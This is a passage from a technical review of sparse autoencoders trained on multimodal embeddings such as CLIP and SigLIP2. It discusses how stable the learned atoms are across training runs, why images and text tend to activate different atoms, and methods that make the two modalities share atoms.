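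These 512 atoms account for about 99% of the total activation. On average, each has about 700 times the activation of one of the remaining 3,584. If each embedding used 20 atoms with weights of similar size, an average remaining atom would be active for only about 33 of the 600,000 training embeddings, so it would have very few examples to learn from.

The two stability scores also imply that the remaining atoms match with an average cosine of at most 0.05, lower than random unit vectors would achieve. This may be because Papadimitriou and colleagues allow atoms shorter than length 1. Shorter atoms would lower the score even if their directions agreed, so 0.16 may exaggerate the disagreement.

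Papadimitriou and colleagues conclude that the high-energy atoms form a consistent core, and that SAEs are reliable for interpreting embeddings as long as users take energy into account. But the core contains only 512 of the dictionary's 4,096 atoms. They do not say which version of SigLIP2 they used or how many coordinates its embeddings have. If the embeddings have at least 512 coordinates, as in the CLIP models described so far, the core is not overcomplete, so it is not evidence that the embeddings contain more recoverable directions than coordinates.

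An atom can also recur across runs and still be incorrect. Absorption lowers the training loss whatever the seed, so every run could learn the same "animal" atom that fails to respond to dogs. An atom that only marked an embedding as text would also recur, because it would help reconstruct the text embeddings, which make up half of the data.

### Changing the mixture of images and text

A recurring atom might still reflect the dictionary's training data rather than the encoder. Papadimitriou and colleagues tested this by varying the proportion of image and text embeddings in seven steps, from five images per text to five texts per image. Increasing the share of either modality produced more atoms for that modality, but the high-energy atoms seemed to stay the same.

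The evidence for this second finding is weaker than the evidence from different seeds. It comes from UMAP plots, which arrange the atoms in two dimensions so that similar atoms tend to be close together. High-energy atoms appeared in similar areas of the plots for all mixtures, but Papadimitriou and colleagues give no stability score for this test, and two atoms can be neighbours in such a plot without pointing in the same direction. All the mixtures also used MSCOCO photographs and captions, so the test doesn't show whether the same core would appear with a different collection, such as medical images.

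Papadimitriou and colleagues found that some rarely used, low-energy atoms had a clear meaning, such as "yaks" and "valentines day hearts", while typical high-energy atoms stood for things like "red" or "two women". An atom for yaks does little for reconstruction in a collection with few yaks, so another run may learn a different atom instead. The yak atom could still be the most informative one in a photograph's code for someone who wants to know what the photograph shows.

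### More runs and larger dictionaries in language models

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) studied in more detail how the seed affects SAEs trained on language models. They trained pairs of TopK SAEs on the same data in the same order. They matched the atoms and the encoder rows separately, and counted an atom as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with cosines of at least 0.7. The SAEs shared 42% of their atoms for Pythia 160M, with about 33,000 atoms, and 30% for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 atoms. Most matched pairs of atoms were either clearly similar or clearly dissimilar, so the low average similarity does not come from every atom shifting a little.

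Comparing more runs reduced the share of unmatched atoms only slowly. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the atoms in each still had no partner in any of the other eight. Larger dictionaries and more active atoms reduced the overlap between runs, and longer training increased it. The effect of size is plausible because atoms can split differently in each run. One run might divide "dog" into indoor and outdoor dogs, and another into puppies and adults. SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty agreed more across runs than TopK SAEs did. Users of CLIP dictionaries may have to accept worse reconstruction to get this agreement, because ReLU reconstructed worst of the five encoders that Dhimoïla and colleagues compared.

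As with SigLIP2, the most frequently active atoms recurred in all runs and the least frequent ones did not. Between these extremes, frequency predicted recurrence less well, and many atoms without a partner were active more often than atoms that all nine runs shared. Energy therefore helps predict which atoms will recur, but checking a particular atom requires a second run.

The amount of training data also affects how many atoms recur. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million vectors from an inner layer of Gemma 2 2B. With 5 million vectors, reconstruction was already close to that of the full SAE, but only 2% of the atoms matched by a strict criterion. With 50 million, 29% did. Papadimitriou and colleagues had 600,000 embeddings, so more data might make some of their rare atoms recur. We can't predict how many from the Gemma results, because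 their dictionaries are smaller and embeddings differ from inner-layer vectors.

### Building atoms from the data

Restricting the directions of atoms can make dictionaries more consistent. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) requires each atom to be a weighted average of real data points, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. If the only data points were (1, 0) and (0, 1), every atom would lie on the line segment between them. An ordinary SAE could place an atom anywhere, including in directions with no data.

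Averaging over hundreds of millions of points would be impractical, so Fel and colleagues first group the data into 32,000 clusters and use the cluster centres. Their relaxed version also lets each atom move a limited distance away from its average:

$$D=CA+\Lambda$$

Each column of $C$ is a cluster centre, each column of $A$ contains the averaging weights for one atom, and $\Lambda$ holds the small deviations. (Fel and colleagues write atoms as rows and use $W$ for the averaging weights.) Training adjusts $A$ and $\Lambda$ but leaves $C$ fixed. The encoder can be any of the usual ones, such as TopK.

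The experiments used vision models. The table shows results for a dictionary of 2,000 atoms, about 10% of them active at a time, on the image-only model DINOv2. Stability is averaged over four runs.

| Method | $R^2$ | Stability | Coherence | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 87 |
| TopK SAE | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 142 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 128 |
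| Semi-NMF | 0.67 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 5 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 6 |

The archetypal SAE is as stable as the older semi-NMF and reconstructs almost as well as TopK. The last two columns show its drawbacks. Stable rank measures how evenly the atoms spread over the available directions. Its value of 6 means a single direction accounts for about a sixth of the atoms' total squared length, compared with less than 1% for TopK. Fel and colleagues treat a low stable rank as a sign of useful structure, but the atoms also overlap more, and some are nearly identical. This overlap makes similar concepts harder to tell apart, and it also makes it easier to find a close match for an atom in another run.

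Part of the gain may also come from the starting point. In Fel and colleagues' published pseudocode, every atom starts as one of the cluster centres. If two runs use the same centres, they begin with the same dictionary, so changing the seed has less effect. Paulo and Belrose mention a similar case, in which another group matched atoms between layers of Gemma 2 using SAEs that all started from the same seed. The agreement may have depended on the shared seed.

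A test with known answers gives better evidence that the restriction leads to useful atoms. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects each, computed one vector per collage, and trained SAEs with as many atoms as there were different objects (9 to 20). For each object, they measured how accurately the best single atom indicated whether the object was present. For SigLIP, accuracy was 96% for the relaxed archetypal SAE and 83% for TopK. Always answering "absent" would be right 56 to 80% of the time, so TopK did only modestly better.

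This test uses one vector per image, so it is closer to final embeddings than the DINOv2 results are, but it doesn't include text. In a space shared by images and text, most cluster centres would probably lie in either the image cone or the text cone, and atoms built from them might respond to only one kind of input. The method could make such a dictionary more repeatable without making its atoms more general.

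### Noise or another valid division

The atoms that don't recur could be noise. An SAE's spare atoms have to fit something, and an atom with a few dozen examples may fit accidental similarities between them. This would explain why the unstable part of the SigLIP2 dictionaries carries so little energy. If it were the whole explanation, we would lose nothing by discarding every atom that doesn't recur.

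Evidence from language models suggests that atoms found in only one training run can still be meaningful. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each atom and tested whether the description predicted when the atom was active. Shared atoms scored higher on average, but many unshared ones scored well. For example, one atom responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, although its best match in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. They conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up the space rather than a complete list of the model's concepts.

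Retraining could produce different but equally valid dictionaries for two reasons. The dictionaries may describe the same subspace with different axes, as when one run has atoms along two perpendicular directions and another has atoms rotated by 45° in the same plane. Ghosh and colleagues report that Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in language models, where the unstable atoms contributed little to reconstruction but clustered in small subspaces that recurred from run to run. Or each run may learn a different subset of the many rare concepts, because no dictionary has room for all of them. The "yaks" atom fits this second explanation.

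If runs select different concepts, combining their dictionaries would reveal more concepts. If they only choose different axes within the same subspace, combining them would mostly add redundant descriptions, and it would be better to interpret the recurring subspace as a whole. The stability score cannot separate the two cases because it compares atoms one at a time. For SigLIP2, a first step would be to check whether the rare atoms of one run lie in the span of another run's atoms that are active on the same inputs. Until then, the absence of a "yak" atom from one dictionary is no evidence that the encoder fails to represent yaks.

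## Why images and text activate different atoms

A single dictionary can also contain two atoms for one concept, one for photographs and one for text. A standard SAE trained on both kinds of CLIP embedding tends to give a photograph of a yak and the caption "a yak on a hillside" codes with few atoms in common, even though CLIP's training places the two embeddings near each other. Researchers call this the modality split.

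Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how the split between image and text atoms affects zero-shot classification. They trained a TopK SAE with 8,192 atoms on CLIP embeddings of images and captions, then classified images using the codes instead of the reconstructed embeddings. Since no weight is negative, an image's code can resemble a class name's code only through atoms that both use. Accuracy on ImageNet was 30%, compared with 69% for the original embeddings and 0.1% for guessing. The codes therefore share some atoms, but far too few to preserve the similarities that CLIP learned.

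### Scoring each atom

Papadimitriou and colleagues introduced the modality score to measure how unevenly images and text use an atom:

$$\text{modality score}_i=\frac{\bar z_i^{\,\text{image}}}{\bar z_i^{\,\text{image}}+\bar z_i^{\,\text{text}}}$$

Here $\bar z_i^{\,\text{image}}$ is the average weight of atom $i$ over all images, including those that do not activate it, and $\bar z_i^{\,\text{text}}$ is the same average over all texts. An atom that only images activate scores 1, one that only texts activate scores 0, and one with equal averages scores 0.5. An atom with an average weight of 0.03 on images and 0.01 on texts would score 0.75.

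Papadimitriou and colleagues plotted histograms of the scores of all atoms in their SAEs for CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2. For every model, the two tallest peaks were at 0 and 1, and some atoms clustered around 0.5. When they weighted each atom by its energy (its mean activation), the middle of the histogram shrank further, and almost all of the energy belonged to atoms that activate for one modality.

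The modality gap explains part of this energy pattern. An SAE has to place each reconstruction in the right cone. If the offset lies midway between the cones, the SAE needs one atom pointing towards the images and another pointing towards the text, because its weights can't be negative. Each atom is active for every input of its kind. Dhimoïla and colleagues describe a handful of unimodal atoms with very high energy that behave this way. But these atoms can't account for the whole histogram. Liang and colleagues found that the centres of CLIP's two cones are 0.82 apart, so each of the two atoms would need a weight of about 0.41. The weights in a TopK code for CLIP add up to about 2.6, so about five sixths of the total weight is on other atoms.

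The number of atoms counted as unimodal also depends on the counting rule. Kaushik and colleagues counted an atom as active for a modality if at least one of 10,000 held-out images or captions activated it. In their SAE for CLIP embeddings of MSCOCO, 5,364 of the 8,192 atoms were active for both modalities, 2,118 for images only, 652 for captions only and 58 for neither. An atom activated by 2,000 photographs and one caption is bimodal under this rule, even though its modality score would be close to 1, so both groups of researchers can be right. Kaushik and colleagues also formally define a modality-split dictionary as one in which no image shares any atom with any text, and their own SAE is far from meeting that definition.

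The modality score describes when an atom is active, not what it means. Some atoms should be unimodal. For example, Dhimoïla and colleagues found image atoms for poor cropping and text atoms for patterns in names, neither of which has an equivalent in the other modality. An atom for dogs that only photographs activate is more puzzling, because captions mention dogs too. A score of 0.5 does not prove that a concept is shared, since photographs of dogs and captions about taxes could activate the same atom equally.

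### Links between unimodal atoms

Even if a photograph and its caption have no atoms in common, their rebuilt embeddings can be similar, because atoms do not have to be perpendicular. Papadimitriou and colleagues measure this with a bridge score for every pair of atoms:

$$B_{ij}=\mathrm{E}\!\left[z_i^{\,\text{image}}\,z_j^{\,\text{text}}\right](d_i\cdot d_j)$$

The average over matching image-text pairs is high when atom $i$ tends to have a large weight in the image's code while atom $j$ has a large weight in the caption's code. The second factor is the dot product of the two atoms, so a high bridge score requires the atoms to be active on matching inputs and to point in similar directions.

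Suppose a photograph's code contains a "surfboard" atom with weight 0.6 and a "beach" atom with weight 0.4, and its caption's code contains only a separate text atom for surfboards, with weight 0.5. If the text atom has a cosine of 0.6 with the first image atom and 0.2 with the second, the two pairs contribute 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.18 and 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.04. The rebuilt embeddings then have a dot product of 0.22, although the dot product of the codes is zero. In general, the bridge scores sum to the average dot product between rebuilt images and their rebuilt captions, apart from any offset, so each score measures how much one pair of atoms contributes to CLIP's image-text similarity.

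In the dictionaries of Papadimitriou and colleagues, an atom was often linked to several atoms of the other modality. An image atom for surfboards was linked to a cluster of related text atoms, and a text atom for bananas to image atoms for bananas on a table, in someone's hand or cut up. These examples show that unimodal atoms can carry shared meaning, but not how many do. The bridge score also does not correct for how often each atom is active, so two atoms that are active for most inputs can score highly without responding to the same content.

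Dhimoïla and colleagues dispute the importance of these links and argue that bimodal atoms carry the information that images and text share. Their clearest evidence comes from dictionaries trained with an additional loss on image-text pairs. For standard SAEs, the results vary by model. They split image-caption similarity into a part due to bimodal atoms and a part due to unimodal ones. The bimodal part was a third as large as the unimodal part for the smaller of two CLIP models, but nearly nine times as large for the larger of two OpenCLIP models. Removing the unimodal atoms changed retrieval recall by 0.22 for the smaller CLIP model and by less than 0.04 for the other five encoders. Links between unimodal atoms therefore seem essential in one encoder and marginal in most of the others. Dhimoïla and colleagues used matching pursuit for these SAEs, whereas Papadimitriou and colleagues used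 BatchTopK, which may explain part of the disagreement.

### Scores below the cut

Papadimitriou and colleagues also tested how accurately each atom separates images from text when inputs are classified by the dot product of the embedding with the atom. An atom aligned with the difference between the modalities classifies nearly every input correctly, while one perpendicular to that difference does no better than chance. High-energy atoms were often accurate. But a substantial number of atoms, especially for CLIP and AIMv2, had accuracy close to 50%, even though many of them were active for only one modality.

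The tendency of images and text to activate different atoms has been attributed to the sparsifying function, which can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in use. Suppose an atom's scores for images and captions follow normal distributions with the same spread, but the image average is 0.9 standard deviations higher. The best threshold for telling the two apart identifies the modality correctly only 67% of the time. An SAE, however, keeps only the highest scores. If the cutoff is three standard deviations above the overall average, 0.54% of images pass it but only 0.028% of captions. The atom is then active for about 19 images for every caption, which gives a modality score of about 0.95 if the weights are similar.

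By the same calculation, an atom that classifies with 55% accuracy would get a modality score of only about 0.70, and one at exactly 50% would get 0.5, because there is no difference to amplify. Something else must shift the scores for the most neutral atoms, and the encoder can do so because it computes scores with the rows of $W$ rather than with the atoms. Even if an atom is perpendicular to the difference between images and text, its row can have a component along that difference, which raises the score of every image and lowers the score of every caption. The classifier test would miss this because it used the atoms.

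Papadimitriou and colleagues illustrate the thresholding effect with a diagram rather than an experiment. Matching pursuit provides some indirect evidence for it. This method subtracts each atom before choosing the next, so the part that marks an embedding as an image stops affecting the choices once it has been removed. Kaushik and colleagues note that Costa and colleagues obtained more bimodal atoms with matching pursuit, as expected if thresholding separates images from text. Matching pursuit differs from one-pass encoders in other ways too, so the comparison isn't decisive.

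### Different directions for the same concept

Thresholding could make images and text activate different atoms even if "dog" had the same direction in both. In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested whether concepts do share a direction. They trained one SAE on MSCOCO images and another on the captions, so that neither modality could influence the other's atoms. Each SAE had 8,192 atoms, with 8 active per input. For every image atom and text atom, they calculated the correlation between the two atoms' weights across matching image-caption pairs, and the cosine distance between the atoms (1 minus their cosine).

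Distances between image and text atoms fell as their correlation rose, but even for correlations of at least 0.8 they stayed centred on a clearly positive value. If corresponding atoms shared a direction, these highly correlated pairs would have distances near 0. An image atom and a text atom that both responded to baseball had a correlation of 0.67 and a distance of 0.42, which corresponds to an angle of about 55°. A pair for policemen had a distance of 0.50, or 60°. The pattern held for CLIP, MetaCLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP2, and larger versions of all four.

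The baseball atoms are still much closer than random directions would be. Their cosine is 0.58, while an atom's best match among 8,192 random directions in 512 dimensions would be about 0.17. The two atoms seem to share a large component, and each also has a component specific to its modality.

Lee and colleagues also show why an SAE trained on both modalities would keep such atoms apart. Suppose a concept has direction $\phi$ in images and $\psi$ in text, both of length 1, with cosine $\rho$. The best single atom for both lies halfway between them, and it leaves

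$$\frac{1-\rho}{2}$$

of the squared length unexplained in each modality. For the baseball pair this is 21%. Two separate atoms leave nothing unexplained. In their model, if there are $n$ concepts and at least $2n$ atoms, and inputs rarely contain more than one concept, the lowest reconstruction error comes from giving every concept one atom for images and one for text.

A smaller dictionary does not reliably make images and text share atoms. With fewer than $2n$ atoms, some directions have to share an atom, but the loss merges directions that are close, whatever they mean. If the image directions for "dog" and "wolf" had a cosine of 0.8, and the image and text directions for "dog" had a cosine of 0.58, the dictionary would merge the first pair before the second.

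The measurement has weaknesses. A correlation of 0.67 means each atom's weight accounts for only 45% of the variance in the other's, so the two may not represent quite the same concept. With 8 atoms per input, each atom probably combines several things. An image atom for baseball might include grass and a crowd, while the text atom includes words such as "swing". The angle between them would then reflect what photographs and captions usually contain, even if CLIP represented baseball itself with a single direction.

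Some of the distance between image and text atoms could also come from ordinary variation between training runs. Training two SAEs on images alone and measuring the distance between their highly correlated atoms would provide a baseline. If that distance were also about 0.4, the baseball result would be little evidence of a difference between modalities.

Lee and colleagues also prove that a modality gap implies that at least one concept has different directions in images and text. The proof assumes that an image and its caption contain the same concepts with the same weights, so only different directions could lower their similarity. Real captions omit much of what a photograph shows, which also lowers the similarity.

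Lee and colleagues suggest contrastive training as a possible cause, because it rewards similarity between a concept's image and text directions in proportion to how often and how strongly the concept occurs. Common concepts may therefore end up better aligned than rare ones. Researchers could test this by checking whether linked atoms are closer together when they occur more frequently.

### What the objective rewards

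Kaushik and colleagues argue that the split comes partly from the training objective. A standard SAE's loss does not reward using the same atom for an image and its caption. They support their argument with a theorem about an alternative dictionary the SAE could have learned.

Suppose there are $n$ image-text pairs, and the two embeddings in each pair have a dot product greater than some positive number $c$. Suppose also that a modality-split dictionary with $p$ atoms reconstructs every embedding exactly, using at most $K$ atoms with non-negative weights for each embedding. Then another dictionary with $p+n$ atoms reconstructs every embedding from at most $K+1$ atoms, and the two codes in each pair have a positive dot product.

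The proof constructs this dictionary one pair at a time. Because the image and the text have a positive dot product, at least one atom $d_1$ in the image's code and one atom $d_2$ in the text's code must also have a positive dot product. The proof splits $d_2$ into a part along $d_1$ and a perpendicular remainder, and adds the direction $r$ of that remainder as a new atom. With the cosine of the baseball pair,

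$$d_2 = 0.58\,d_1+0.81\,r$$

A caption that used $d_2$ with weight 0.5 can now use $d_1$ with weight 0.29 and $r$ with weight 0.41. The photograph still uses $d_1$, so the two codes share an atom, and both reconstructions are unchanged.

The proof's weakness is that it adds one atom for every training pair, so with a million pairs, a dictionary of 8,192 atoms would grow to more than a million. A concept is useful for reading embeddings because it recurs across many inputs, but the theorem does not guarantee that any new atom serves more than one caption. Reuse is possible because $r$ depends only on $d_1$ and $d_2$, so all captions with the same link could share it. Bridge scores could help test whether a few links cover most pairs.

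The guaranteed overlap can also be tiny. The proof shows only that the cosine of $d_1$ and $d_2$ is at least $c$ divided by the product of the two codes' total weights. For a pair with a dot product of 0.3 and total weights of 2.6 each, this lower bound is 0.044, about the typical size of the cosine between two random directions in 512 dimensions. The two codes might then come to share an atom without having any meaning in common.

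The new code for the caption does, however, use one more atom, and in the example its total weight rises from 0.5 to 0.70. A TopK SAE that already uses $K$ atoms for the caption could not adopt this code, and under an L1 penalty it would score worse. In such cases the usual objective favours the split dictionary because it allows sparser codes.

Sparse CLIP learns sparse embeddings directly from matching images to captions, and this training rewards shared atoms. Qin and colleagues calculated modality scores for the model and found that most of its coordinates were bimodal. The distribution of scores already looked similar after 1% of training. So neither sparsity nor the difference between images and text makes a split inevitable. But non-negative embeddings can have a positive dot product only if they share active coordinates, so this training can't work without producing bimodal coordinates.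 The result supports the argument about objectives, but it doesn't show that ordinary CLIP has shared directions for an SAE to find.

### Telling the explanations apart

Thresholding, different directions and the training objective can all contribute to the same split. In the baseball example, a caption that points in the direction of the text atom would score only 0.58 times as high on the image atom as on the text atom, so the image atom could easily fall below the threshold. The reconstruction loss would then train the text atom further on captions and the image atom on photographs, and it has no term that would bring the two together.

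Centring images and captions separately before training would help to isolate the effect of thresholding, because it removes the average difference between their scores. If most atoms then activated for both images and captions, that difference was the main cause of the split. If the split persisted, different directions would be a better explanation. Kaushik and colleagues' method gives each modality its own offset, but it also adds a loss for shared atoms, so its results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

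Tests on artificial data suggest that an SAE can miss shared atoms even when each concept has the same direction in images and text. In the test by Dhimoïla and colleagues with known atoms, a standard SAE reached a matching accuracy of only 0.29 when the image and text directions of shared concepts were identical, compared with about 0.82 when they differed. Lee and colleagues found that, with identical directions, a single SAE for both modalities had lower errors than two separate ones. The tests are hard to compare because one used matching pursuit on data that imitated CLIP's similarities and the other used TopK on data with randomly chosen directions.

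The most informative test on real embeddings would compare a split dictionary with a shared one that has the same number of atoms and the same sparsity. If the shared dictionary reconstructs the embeddings equally well, the training objective failed to select it. If it is always worse, the image and text directions probably differ. Dhimoïla and colleagues ran a similar test by adding a small reward for similar codes, which lowered $R^2$ by at most 0.022 across six encoders. This suggests that the standard objective favors the split only slightly, but an average over all embeddings could hide larger losses for particular concepts.

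## Methods for giving images and text shared atoms

Training collections usually contain images paired with captions, but a standard SAE treats the two embeddings in a pair as unrelated. Three recent methods use the pairs to make the codes for an image and its caption share atoms. Kaushik and colleagues and Dhimoïla and colleagues each add a term to the training loss that favours shared atoms. Lee and colleagues instead train one SAE on images and another on text, then match their atoms.

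### A joint penalty on both codes

Kaushik and colleagues train a TopK SAE on pairs and penalize the two codes jointly. For an image embedding $x$ with code $z$ and a caption embedding $y$ with code $w$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\|y-\hat{y}\|^2+\lambda\sum_i\sqrt{z_i^2+w_i^2}$$

The last term is known as the L2,1 norm or group-sparse penalty. Suppose a photograph and its caption each have a weight of 0.5 on a "dog" atom. The sum is 0.71 if they use the same atom and 1 if they use two different atoms. The penalty also increases only slightly when one starts to use an atom that the other already uses. If the photograph already has a weight of 0.5 on an atom, giving the caption a weight of 0.1 on that atom adds only 0.01 to the sum. The same weight on an atom that neither uses would add 0.1.

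Like the L1 penalty, this term shrinks weights, and it turns atoms off if $\lambda$ is too large. Kaushik and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 0.2 and chose 0.05, the largest that did not push the average number of active atoms below the intended 32.

The method also masks a random fifth of the atoms before the TopK step, using the same mask for both members of a pair. An input whose usual atom is masked has to use another, so atoms that would otherwise stay inactive get some training. The mask does not itself reward sharing, but if the image and the caption had separate masks, an atom that suited both would be available to only one of them about a third of the time. The experiments compare the penalty with and without masking but do not test masking alone.

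Kaushik and colleagues then repeated their zero-shot test on the codes. They use this test only to measure how much image and text codes have in common, and don't recommend it for classifying images. All the SAEs in the table have 8,192 atoms and use 32 at a time, or 32 on average for BatchTopK.

| Input to the classifier | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka SAE codes | 58.7% | 16.6% | 18.5% |
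| BatchTopK SAE codes | 65.7% | 27.7% | 17.8% |
| TopK SAE codes | 65.7% | 41.8% | 30.3% |
| TopK with group-sparse penalty | 80.8% | 52.6% | 35.4% |
| TopK with penalty and masking | 84.2% | 55.4% | 37.3% |
| Original CLIP embeddings | 91.6% | 68.7% | 68.6% |

The full method recovers 71% of the accuracy that the TopK codes lose on CIFAR-10, but only 18% on ImageNet. A few shared atoms, such as one for "ship" and one for "frog", are enough to tell CIFAR-10's ten broad classes apart, while ImageNet's 1,000 classes need many specific ones. The Matryoshka row is less comparable than the others because it uses an SAE already trained by Zaigrajew and colleagues.

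Allowing more active atoms had a larger effect than masking. In a separate series with 4,096 atoms and a weaker penalty, raising the number of active atoms from 16 to 64 increased ImageNet accuracy from 32% to 44%. Codes with more active atoms give an image and a class name more chances to overlap, but they are harder to read. Dictionary size made little difference.

An increase in bimodal atoms can add little shared content. On SigLIP2, the penalty and masking more than doubled the number of atoms that fired for at least one image and one caption, from 3,206 to 6,972 out of 12,288. ImageNet accuracy rose only from 45% to 48%, compared with 69% for the original embeddings. Many of the additional atoms had previously been dead, and an atom that fires for only a few inputs contributes little to classification.

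### Music and text

Kaushik and colleagues also applied the method to CLAP, a dual encoder for audio and text, and believe they were the first to train SAEs on a joint audio-text embedding space. They used a version of CLAP adapted to music, with 30-second clips and their descriptions as training pairs. The first two rows of the table give zero-shot accuracy. The third gives the mean reciprocal rank for finding a piece of music from its description, which would be 1 if the right piece always came first and 0.5 if it always came second.

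| Task | TopK SAE | With penalty | With penalty and masking | CLAP embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music genres (GTZAN) | 37.6% | 70.5% | 67.2% | 71.0% |
| Instruments (NSynth) | 26.5% | 30.3% | 35.4% | 33.9% |
| Finding music (FMACaps) | 0.023 | 0.050 | 0.061 | 0.075 |

On music, the codes perform nearly as well as the original embeddings, and slightly better on instruments. The two music classification tasks have only about ten classes each, and results also improved greatly on CIFAR-10, the comparable image task, so this doesn't show that sharing atoms is easier for music than for pictures. Masking lowered accuracy on genres, so it doesn't help consistently.

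### Equal energy in images and text

Dhimoïla and colleagues start from what they call the Iso-Energy assumption, that a concept shared by images and text should have the same energy in both. They define energy as the mean squared activation, so for atom $i$ the assumption is

$$\mathrm{E}\big[(z_i^{\,\text{image}})^2\big]=\mathrm{E}\big[(z_i^{\,\text{text}})^2\big]$$

An atom with a weight of 0.2 on 5% of images and 0.1 on 20% of texts has equal energy in both, because its average squared weight is 0.002 in each. Equal energy therefore doesn't prove that an atom has the same meaning in images and text. A shared concept can also have unequal energy. Many photographs show the sky, but few captions mention it, so a correct "sky" atom would probably have more energy in images.

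The loss asks for something more specific. It rewards the average cosine similarity between the codes of matching images and captions:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}}-\beta\,\mathrm{E}\!\left[\frac{z^{\,\text{image}}\cdot z^{\,\text{text}}}{\|z^{\,\text{image}}\|\,\|z^{\,\text{text}}\|}\right]$$

If each image had the same code as its caption, every atom would have equal energy in both modalities, but equal energy does not imply similar codes. The method therefore requires matched image-caption pairs, although the assumption of equal energy does not.

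The coefficient $\beta$ is small, around $10^{-4}$. On CLIP, values below that had almost no effect, while values above $10^{-3}$ always produced degenerate atoms that were active for every input. Such an atom easily increases the reward. For example, if two codes of length 1 have no atoms in common and both gain the same extra atom with a weight of 1, their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.5. The offset can cancel the extra atom's contribution, so the reconstruction need not get worse. The similarity of mismatched pairs rises just as much, but the loss does not penalize that. Dhimoïla and colleagues therefore choose the largest $\beta$ that lowers $R^2$ by less than 0.05, and report no always-active atoms with this rule.

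In the earlier test on artificial embeddings with known atoms, the alignment term raised matching accuracy from 0.29 to 0.52. It also reduced the Wasserstein distance between the learned and true atoms (how far one set has to move to become the other) from 0.40 to 0.18. The shared atoms in those data had practically the same direction in both modalities. In a second dataset the directions differed, and the term made almost no difference, with matching accuracies of 0.83 without it and 0.81 with it. Dhimoïla and colleagues conclude that the term does not create shared atoms where there are none. The test supports this for a small $\beta$, but when shared atoms do exist, a matching accuracy of 0.52 still leaves the learned codes far from the true ones.

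### Results on six encoders

Dhimoïla and colleagues used real embeddings to compare matching pursuit SAEs with and without the alignment term. They call an atom bimodal if images account for between 5% and 95% of its energy, counting both modalities equally. This definition is broad enough to include an atom with 19 times as much energy in one modality as in the other.

The table gives each value first without the alignment term, then with it. The ratio, calculated from the bridge scores, compares how much bimodal and unimodal atoms contribute to image-caption similarity. A pair of atoms counts towards the bimodal part if at least one of them is bimodal. The last column shows how much deleting the unimodal atoms lowers retrieval recall.

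| Encoder | $R^2$ | Bimodal-to-unimodal ratio | Loss of recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, smaller | 0.86 → 0.84 | 0.33 → 4.23 | 0.224 → 0.125 |
| CLIP, larger | 0.79 → 0.79 | 1.57 → 4.09 | 0.039 → 0.021 |
| OpenCLIP, smaller | 0.75 → 0.74 | 4.07 → 16.0 | 0.037 → 0.018 |
| OpenCLIP, larger | 0.76 → 0.75 | 8.74 → 16.6 | 0.001 → 0.000 |
| SigLIP | 0.79 → 0.78 | 1.37 → 2.18 | 0.023 → 0.006 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.88 → 0.89 | 0.71 → 1.48 | 0.007 → −0.006 |

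The ratio rises for every encoder, with little loss in reconstruction. It rises more than tenfold for the smaller CLIP model and between 1.6 and 3.9 times for the other five, although Dhimoïla and colleagues describe the increase as more than tenfold across models. They also state that bimodal atoms carry the entire alignment between images and text, but in SigLIP2, where the ratio is 1.48, unimodal pairs still account for about 40% of the similarity. Recall does not fall in SigLIP2, which suggests that these pairs contribute about equally to all images and captions. That would raise the similarities without changing their order.

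For the smaller CLIP model, both the SAE's encoder and the alignment term matter. An ordinary TopK SAE without the term had a ratio of 1.98 and lost only 0.05 of recall when the unimodal atoms were deleted, less than the aligned matching pursuit SAE lost. However, it explained less of the variance, 0.78 against 0.84. Some of the improvement from alignment may therefore compensate for matching pursuit's tendency to use unimodal atoms on this model.

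### Closing the modality gap

Deleting the unimodal atoms also brings images and text together. Dhimoïla and colleagues set the weights of these atoms to zero and rebuild the embeddings from the rest. A simple example shows how this could close the gap without affecting retrieval. Let $s$, $p$ and $q$ be perpendicular directions of length 1, where $s$ is shared content, $p$ occurs only in images and $q$ only in text:

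- image: 0.6$s$ + 0.8$p$
- caption: 0.6$s$ + 0.8$q$

The dot product is 0.36, and the distance between the embeddings is 1.13. Deleting $p$ and $q$ reduces both embeddings to 0.6$s$, so the distance falls to zero, but the dot product is still 0.36. If the image-only and text-only parts are perpendicular to each other and to the shared part, deleting them leaves every image-text dot product unchanged. Rescaling the results to length 1 could still change the ranking, because some embeddings may lose more length than others.

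An older method, from Liang and colleagues, closes the gap by shifting the image and text embeddings so that their averages coincide. Dhimoïla and colleagues compared this with removing the unimodal atoms, measuring each embedding's distance to its tenth-nearest image. Shifting the averages left captions clearly farther from images than images were from one another, and it lowered performance. Removing the unimodal atoms made the distributions of distances for captions and images nearly the same.

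The claim that this does no harm holds less well for the smaller CLIP model, which lost 0.125 of recall even with the aligned SAE. The other five encoders lost at most 0.021, but the test was easy because the system had to pick the right match from only 256 candidates. The original CLIP embeddings get 97% right on LAION pairs under these conditions. Searching millions of images would depend on much finer differences.

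These results also apply to reconstructions rather than the original embeddings, a limitation that Dhimoïla and colleagues acknowledge. With $R^2$ between about 0.74 and 0.89, the SAEs leave about 11 to 26% of the variance unexplained, and the reconstructions lack this part both before and after the unimodal atoms are deleted. The missing part could contain further differences between images and text, or details that retrieval needs. Subtracting the unimodal atoms from the original embeddings would preserve it and might show whether the gap stays closed.

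### Matching atoms after training

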